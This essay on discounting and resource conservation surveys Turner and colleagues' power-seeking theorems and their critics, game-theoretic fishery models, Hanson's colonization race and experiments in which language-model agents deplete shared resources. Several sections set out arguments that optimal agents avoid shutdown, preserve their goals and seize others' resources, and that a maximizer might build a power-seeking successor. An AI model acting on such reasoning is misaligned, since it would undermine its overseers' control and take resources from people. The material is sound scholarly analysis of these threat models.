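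A small example shows what the discount factor does. An agent can go straight to state A and stay there forever, or it can go to a junction, J, and then choose to stay forever in either B or C. Each state has a random yearly reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent knows all the rewards. After multiplying both totals by (1 − γ), the agent prefers the junction if

(1 − γ) × J + γ × (the larger of B and C) > A.

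When γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the two states it could enter next, A and the junction J, so it prefers the junction half the time. When γ is close to 1, only the final states matter. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, and two of them lie beyond the junction, so the agent prefers the junction two thirds of the time. In between, the probability is exactly 1/2 + γ/6, which is about 58% for γ = 0.5 and 65% for γ = 0.9.

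The agent's POWER is 2/3 at the junction and 1/2 at A, whatever the discount factor γ. Relative to the reward it can still get, an impatient agent gains as much from the choice between B and C as a patient one, but it cares more about the reward on the way. Patience matters more if the agent has to give up reward to acquire power. When it knows that the junction itself yields nothing, it prefers the junction with probability 2γ/3, which is above one half only if γ is higher than 0.75.

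Keeping options open sometimes protects things. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether it will need the wood has a reason not to fell a forest yet. But the agent is protecting only its own options, so it has a similar reason to stop anyone else from felling the forest, and no reason to keep the forest once it has decided what to do with it.

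More power isn't always better, even when γ = 1. In one example, an agent can choose a move that lets it go on to reach any of three end states or a move that lets it reach only two. The first move gives it more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of the possible sets of rewards.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not claim to have proved that superintelligent machines would do this. Their theorems assume a finite world and perfect choices, while real systems usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely find the best policy.

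### Objections to counting goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies agents with random desires, but lets them care about everything that happens, including how they reach their goals. In any single choice between two actions, random desires are then equally likely to favor either one. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would only delay the delivery.

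Gallow does find a tendency toward actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. If the agent knows that ten prizes are coming, and their values are random, the first is the best only 10% of the time, so the agent passes it up the other 90%.

Discounting weakens this tendency. If each prize is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1 and the agent's discount factor is 0.5 per day, the agent passes up the first prize only about 27% of the time.

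An agent can tend toward more choices without tending to survive or acquire resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either play Russian roulette or stop and be sure to survive. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. All else being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop, because playing may lead to further choices. Getting rid of humans might also reduce the number of choices an agent faces, since people often create new decisions.

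This is a good objection to predicting that an agent will take resources regardless of its goals. It is less reassuring about a paperclip maximizer, which values only clips. The maximizer may be reluctant to spend time and effort seizing a forest, but only because it could use them to make clips, and it will seize the forest if that produces more clips overall.

Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems show less than people claim. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to taking other people's resources is only a conjecture. An agent can have a great deal of POWER, as the theorems define it, and use it to save the whales. Concluding that an agent would disempower humanity also requires a claim about how much it would try to take, since many agents might want more wood without wanting every forest on Earth.

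How much an agent takes depends on whether it ever has enough. A production maximizer never does, but an agent with several goals may stop early, because getting more wood would mean giving up something else it cares about.

Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there, so designers could solve the problem by telling agents about it. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

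The same problem arises with the forest. If a model lists a thousand kinds of living forest but only one kind of bare field, most goals appear to favor conservation. Listing everything one could build on the field makes clearing look better, and the theorems don't determine which list to use.

A third criticism, from Thorstad, is that we learn little about how an agent behaves, or how easily it could have turned out harmful, from the fact that most ways of shuffling its rewards would make it harmful. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Training also makes some goals much more likely than others.

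Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems are therefore most useful when nobody knows much about the agent's goal. The forest calculation doesn't need them because it starts from a known goal and known yields.

Another objection concerns goal preservation, which is also on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental values. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the one it abandoned. If they are right, a maximizer could guard a forest for centuries and then give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational.

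The natural reply is that the agent still has its current goal when it decides whether to change it. If it expects to make 1,000 more clips with that goal and none without it, dropping the goal is a poor choice by its current standards. Gallow finds that even agents with random desires lean toward keeping them in many simple cases. An agent that keeps its desires can later pick whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, while changed desires might make it pick the other one. If its desires for the possible outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, it prefers to keep them two thirds of the time, by the same arithmetic as at the junction.

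The objection is stronger if the goal might drift without the agent choosing to change it, because an agent that expects this has less reason to conserve. For the lake's owner, a 3% yearly chance of ceasing to care about fish weakens the reason to conserve them much as a 3% yearly chance of losing the lake would.

### Taking less and keeping less

An agent's motives to acquire a forest and to conserve it both come from the value of its future harvests. A shorter horizon lowers that value, so the agent is less willing to pay for a standing forest, but also less willing to keep it standing.

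Suppose the forest now belongs to the villagers. The agent could take it, at some cost, and then use it in any of the three ways described earlier, including building the solar farm. The table shows how high that cost must be to keep the agent out. The last column shows how much the villagers would have to pay the agent to keep the forest standing if the agent already controlled it. At exactly these amounts, the agent is indifferent.

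| Years that count | Agent's best use of the forest | Cost that keeps the agent out | Payment that keeps the forest standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fell it | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | cut the growth | 30 | none |
| 20 | build a solar farm | 70 | 10 |
| 50 | build a solar farm | 220 | 70 |

If taking the forest requires 25 units, the five-year agent leaves it alone, the ten-year agent takes it and conserves it, and the other two take it and clear it. If taking it requires only 10 units, all four agents take it, and the five-year agent clears it. A short horizon therefore protects resources that are hard to take, but endangers those that are easy to take or already under the agent's control.

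People who give an agent a short horizon, for example with a shutdown timer, can't rely on it to look after the resources they entrust to it. But such an agent is much easier to influence. A cost of just over 20 units deters the five-year agent from taking the forest, and if it already has the forest, a payment of just over 5 units is enough to keep the trees standing for those five years.

A more patient agent requires a larger deterrent or payment. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no deadline, the land is worth 470 units to the agent as a solar farm and 300 as a forest, so the villagers would need a deterrent of more than 470 units or a payment of more than 170. If the agent doesn't discount at all and expects to run forever, no fixed deterrent is large enough to make it give up a permanent yearly income.

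## When several agents draw on the same resource

A patient owner leaves fish in the lake because it expects to catch their offspring. If a rival can fish there too, the rival may catch them first.

Suppose two owners share the lake from the earlier examples, which holds 1,000 tonnes when full. Each discounts at 1% and can catch any amount in a day at no cost. Either of them alone would keep 400 tonnes in the water, and the plan would be worth 1,800 tonnes. But if one leaves 400 tonnes, the other can take them the same day. Each correctly expects this, so both fish as fast as they can, even though neither is impatient. Each ends up with about 500 tonnes instead of the 900 it would get from half of the single owner's plan.

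### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models a milder version of this conflict, motivated by international disputes over fishing rights. Two owners each maximize the discounted value of their own catch, taking into account what the other will do. Every doubling of a catch adds the same amount of value, so neither owner wants to take everything at once.

The model treats the stock as a fraction of a full lake. If a fraction y is left after fishing, the stock regrows to y^α by the next period, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a half-full lake regrows to about 54%. The discount factor is β, which has the same role as γ elsewhere.

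The share of the stock the owners catch depends only on the product αβ. Suppose it is 0.9. If a single owner leaves 1% more fish in the lake, the next period's stock is α% larger, the one after that is α²% larger, and so on. After discounting, these gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times as much as adding 1% to today's catch. The owner should therefore leave nine tonnes for every tonne it catches, and so catch 10% of the stock each period.

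When there are two owners, each still wants to leave nine tonnes for every tonne of its own catch. The stock divides into 11 parts, one for each owner and nine left in the lake, so together they catch 2/11, or about 18%. Both would be better off if they both took less. But if one cuts its catch to 5% of the stock, the other does best by raising its own to 9.5%.

*Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries and to coalitions. The values in the table are for α = 0.9 and owners who hardly discount.

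| Owners | Share of the stock caught each period | Long-run stock | Long-run total catch per period | Discount factor of a single owner who would catch the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 387 tonnes | 38.7 tonnes | almost 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 164 tonnes | 29.9 tonnes | 0.91 |
| 5 | 36% | 19 tonnes | 6.7 tonnes | 0.71 |
| 10 | 53% | 1.2 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | 0.53 |

Ten very patient owners together fish the lake like one owner who values next period's fish about half as much as today's. Someone who saw only the stock couldn't tell the two cases apart. If the ten owners formed two blocs, each acting for the good of its members, they would catch 18% of the stock instead of 53%.

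More patience reduces the catch in this model, but rivals still overuse the lake. With αβ = 0.5, a single owner takes 50% and two rivals take 67%. With αβ = 0.99, a single owner takes 1% and two rivals take almost 2%, so the patient rivals overuse the lake by a larger factor.

Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, studied a fishery where boats can enter or leave and fishing costs more when the stock is small. Competition and cooperation each had several possible outcomes, and competition didn't necessarily leave fewer fish than cooperation.

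### When patient agents can keep an agreement

The owners in the fish war respond only to the number of fish in the lake. If they also responded to each other's past behavior, each could threaten to retaliate. A sequel with the same title, *The Great Fish War* (1982), analyzed when such threats can enforce cooperation.

Suppose αβ is 0.9 and two owners agree to take 5% of the stock each. One of them can cheat by taking 9.5%, a gain equivalent to a single catch 20% larger than usual. If the other then returns to the fish war forever, the cheat loses the equivalent of 23% of every later catch. Since α is below 1, β must be above 0.9, and owners that patient do better by keeping the agreement.

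Carrying out the threat hurts both owners, so after one cheats, they may prefer to forgive and start again. An owner who expects this has little to fear from cheating. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, therefore looked for agreements in the fish war that would survive renegotiation.

Paperclip maximizers have a harder time keeping an agreement, because they value the last tonne as much as the first. In the lake where fishing is free, a cheat can take the whole stock in a day and leave nothing for the other to retaliate with. If n owners keep x tonnes in the lake and share the growth F(x), each receives a stream worth F(x)/(nδ). A cheat gets x tonnes at once. Keeping the agreement is better if

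F(x)/(nδ) ≥ x, or x ≤ K(1 − nδ/r).

With K at 1,000 tonnes and r at 5%, these are the best stocks that each group can keep:

| Discount rate | One owner | Two owners | Five owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 tonnes | 450 tonnes | 450 tonnes |
| 1% | 400 tonnes | 400 tonnes | none |
| 2% | 300 tonnes | 200 tonnes | none |
| 4% | 100 tonnes | none | none |

A group of n owners keeps some fish only if each owner's discount rate is below r/n, so the limit for each of five owners is one fifth of the limit for a sole owner.

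Owners can be less patient and still conserve a shared resource if they catch cheating early. Suppose a cheat can take only 50 tonnes before the other owner notices, and the two then race for the rest and get equal shares. Two owners can now keep 200 tonnes at discount rates up to 3.2%, compared with 2% before.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature, along with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's findings that real communities have sustained shared resources through monitoring and graduated penalties. The theorems show only that patient agents can cooperate. If each of two maximizers expects the other to empty the lake, both do best to empty it, however patient they are.

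A known deadline can also ruin an agreement. A single owner who doesn't discount keeps 500 tonnes of fish in the lake until the last day. If two owners both plan to empty the lake on the last day, each gains by doing it a day before the other, and repeating this reasoning moves the date back to the start. An uncertain ending is safer for the fish in this case, as long as the yearly risk of ending is small, because the risk only adds to the owners' discount rate.

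### Fighting for the whole lake

Patience makes an agreement easier to keep, but it also makes owning the whole lake more valuable. Suppose the stronger of the two owners would win a fight for exclusive control three times out of four, and the loser gets nothing. The table shows the most that the stronger owner would give up to fight instead of accepting half.

| Discount rate | Value of the whole lake | Value of an equal share | Most the stronger owner would pay to fight |
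|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 250 tonnes |
| 1% | 1,800 tonnes | 900 tonnes | 450 tonnes |
| 0.1% | about 13,000 tonnes | about 6,500 tonnes | about 3,250 tonnes |

If the fight uses up 1,000 tonnes, only the most patient of these owners starts one. It should also start early, because each year of sharing gives the rival half the yield, which the rival may use to become stronger. If the stronger owner expects its chance of winning to fall to one half, it may have to fight now or not at all.

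The weaker owner could offer three quarters of the lake's value instead. At a 1% discount rate, the stronger owner would get 1,350 tonnes and the weaker one 450. Each would get what it expects from a fight without having to spend anything on fighting. But if the stronger owner can use its additional fish to buy a larger fleet, the weaker owner has little reason to trust it to stop at three quarters.

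### Racing to the frontier

An agent that doesn't discount could prepare for millions of years before setting out if it were alone in the universe, but when it has a competitor, it can lose far more by waiting. If two agents leave the same star at the same speed, one a year after the other, and whichever reaches a star first keeps it, the later one may find every star taken.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this kind of race. Colonists send ships, called seeds, to stars and other "oases". A seed that lands grows into a colony, which uses local resources to launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis. The colonists may start with many different goals, but after enough generations, only those that advance at the highest speed they can sustain remain at the frontier.

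Suppose an average of one in 1,000 seeds survives a journey of ten light-years, which takes 20 years. If each colony launches 1,000 seeds after a century, its descendants advance ten light-years every 120 years. A colony that waits 300 years and launches 2,000 seeds has twice as many surviving offspring, but it advances ten light-years only every 320 years, and by then others have taken the oases ahead. Hanson finds that at the frontier, an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another, and nearly everything the colony produces goes into seeds that die on the way.

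The colonists also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, halving that rate cuts the number needed for one survivor to its square root. Where a million ordinary seeds would be needed, a thousand tougher ones are enough, so colonists should be willing to spend up to a thousand times as many resources on each.

Impatience doesn't explain this behavior. Hanson finds that colonists have "infinite patience regarding investments whose returns keep up with a traveling wave" of colonization. They would wait a million years for a return that reached the frontier on time, but they discount returns that fall behind it, such as the lasting yield of an old forest.

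Hanson compares the race among colonists to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit, so a great deal may survive the race, possibly including most starlight. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations.

The result depends on natural selection having enough time and variety. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so have many generations. Colonists that travel long distances in one trip have few, so selection has less opportunity to favor the fastest. Selection would also have little variety to act on if an agent could copy itself exactly, since all the colonies would share its goal. That agent would burn a resource to go faster only if the territory it gained was worth more to that goal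 than the resource.

Hanson also assumes that technology no longer changes and ignores differences in the cost of defending an oasis. If defense is easy, a colony behind the frontier can safely use its resources over billions of years. A slower wave of colonists with different aims might also follow the first and burn the trunks. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants strip their environment or develop it sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

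### Restraint from fear of a successor

An agent can also build its own rival. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the danger of doing so could stop a paperclip maximizer from seizing everyone's resources. His model describes a lawless economy in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. The maximizer starts with no power. If it could gain power by itself, it would keep doing so as long as each step brought in more resources than it used, and it could end up owning everything.

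Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals. To gain power, the maximizer would have to switch on a specialist whose goal is to accumulate power. The specialist would become the stronger of the two and want the maximizer's metal for purposes other than paperclips. A maximizer that foresees this never switches the specialist on. It still builds research AIs, because they can't seize anything, but it has to get its materials by trade. Gans concludes that the maximizer would leave people no worse off.

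Gans recognizes two ways this result might not hold. First, the maximizer might be better than people at giving another AI a goal it will follow. Gans doubts this would be enough, because a specialist meant to hand over its gains could never be sure it had enough power and might keep accumulating it. Second, the maximizer might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent or losing its original goal, in which case the argument for restraint fails.

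The argument also depends on the specialist being certain to rob its maker. Suppose the maximizer has metal for 1,000 clips, and a specialist could seize enough for a million. If there is a 1% chance that the specialist hands everything over to the maximizer, switching it on gives an expected 10,000 clips. An agent that maximizes the expected number of clips should switch the specialist on whenever that chance is better than one in a thousand.

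Patience might make the maximizer more willing to build a specialist. If it has a thousand years ahead, it can spend the first century learning to control one. Holding back may also save nothing if a competitor is about to build a specialist anyway.

This kind of restraint also wouldn't protect a lake that anyone can fish. The maximizer can catch fish that belong to nobody without having power over anyone, and the research AIs it does build could help it catch them faster.

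### Language models with a shared battery

Recent experiments test whether language models conserve a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of the same model manage electricity for four users with a common reserve, and repeated this with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, which left the group 11 kWh short each round. The reserve held 60 kWh and started half full. Like the fish in the lake, it regrew fastest at half capacity.

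Each copy had instructions to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. The instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no request to preserve it. The copies couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

When the reserve could regrow by 11 kWh or more a round, all three models kept it at about half capacity or above. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs at the low reasoning setting left it practically empty. Those runs first emptied it after an average of 14 to 20 rounds, depending on the model. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so the copies then had to rely on costly electricity from the grid. If each user had cut its nightly demand by about 5%, the group's needs would have roughly matched what the reserve could replace.

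Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether self-interest could explain this by calculating how four optimizers would behave if each optimized only for its own service. The optimizers preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 per round but drained it with a factor of 0.90. The "reserve gap" in the table is the average shortfall below half capacity, as a fraction of half capacity, when the reserve could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh.

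| Who managed the electricity | Reserve gap, low reasoning effort | Reserve gap, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| Self-interested optimizers, γ = 0.90 | 0.582 | |
| Self-interested optimizers, γ = 0.95 | 0 | |

The optimizers with γ = 0.95 were competing too, so competition between self-interested users doesn't by itself explain the depletion. But the match with γ = 0.90 doesn't mean the models discount by 10% a round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result. More reasoning greatly reduced Gemini's overuse, which suggests poor planning was part of the cause, but more reasoning made no statistically clear difference to the other two models.

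The optimizers are also an imperfect benchmark because they followed fixed rules, such as always requesting the same fraction of their remaining need, and the calculation found only an approximate equilibrium. Two of the three models are among the smaller ones in their families, so larger ones might do better.

The experiment is also relevant to methods such as MONA that train agents to look only a short way ahead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that many short-sighted systems sharing a resource could still do long-term harm that none of them planned.

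### Models that write their own rules

Agents that can make binding rules should find it easier to coordinate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave this power to five language-model agents that shared a fishery. In each round, they chose their catches, discussed possible rules, wrote the rules as short programs, and voted on them. A rule could penalize large catches, move resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, the fishery couldn't support all five agents.

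The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group, but they almost never passed the ones that removed members. They could apparently see what was needed, so lack of foresight is a poor explanation. But voting against a law that expels a colleague is different from failing to agree on a catch limit. The agents voiced ethical concerns throughout, and some people would vote the same way.

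Agreements that rely on retaliation also need agents that treat cooperative and selfish partners differently. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a repeated game without a shared stock. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous counterparts and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Current models can therefore reward and punish, at least when they can see what the other player did, which the copies with the shared battery could not do.

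### Patience, foresight and coordination

Agents that share a lake may empty it because they care too little about later fish, misjudge how the stock regrows, or can't rely on one another. We can't tell which from the empty lake alone, but changing one condition at a time can help separate these explanations.

| Change | Agents that discount heavily | Agents that misjudge regrowth | Patient agents that can't coordinate |
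|---|---|---|---|
| Give one agent the whole lake | still overuse it | still overuse it | conserve it |
| Tell them how their catches affect the stock | still overuse it | conserve it, if they can also coordinate | still overuse it |
| Let them make binding agreements | still overuse it | may set the limit too high | conserve it |

An early experiment with language models included versions of all three changes. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents shared a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled by the next month, up to that limit, but the stock collapsed if it fell below 5 tonnes. With a full lake, the agents could together catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Each month, they made their catches privately, learned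 what everyone had taken, and then talked.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now several generations old. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs across fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios. Many of the others usually destroyed it in the first month.

Heavy discounting is unlikely to explain such early collapses. Because the fish doubled every month, a single owner should have conserved them unless it valued next month's fish at less than half of today's. In a group of five that took 10 tonnes each, an agent could have taken 60 tonnes at once and ended the fishery. It would have gained from this only if its discount factor was below about 0.83 a month. At that rate, a fish a year away would be worth 11% of a fish today.

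The evidence for poor foresight is stronger. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model how much to harvest without any group interaction, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Distrust alone can't explain these failures, because the models had nobody to distrust. Models that did better on this test also made the shared resource last longer.

In another test, Piatti and colleagues told the agents how much each could take without shrinking the resource if everyone took the same amount. This increased survival by an average of four months. They interpret it as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. But the message also spared the agents the arithmetic and gave them all the same number to agree on, so it could have helped with foresight, coordination or both.

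Removing the monthly conversation, which the agents could use to coordinate, increased overuse by 22% among the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the runs that lasted, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used a common resource more sustainably than short-sighted ones. The paper itself studies a setting where one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool. An agent under such a ruler could have perfect foresight and still see little reason to conserve, since the ruler could take whatever it left.

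Before language models, researchers studied similar conflicts with agents that learned by trial and error. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) trained two "wolves" to chase prey and gave them a larger reward if both were close by when one caught it. How cooperatively they learned to hunt depended on the size of that bonus and how close they had to be to earn it. Overuse by agents like these may therefore have more to do with the rewards in their training than with how patient they are.

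The most informative test missing for the shared battery is to give one copy control of all four users' electricity. If that copy still drained the reserve, distrust between the copies couldn't be the whole explanation. If it conserved the reserve, the models would already have enough patience and foresight, and designers could concentrate on giving them ways to make and enforce agreements.
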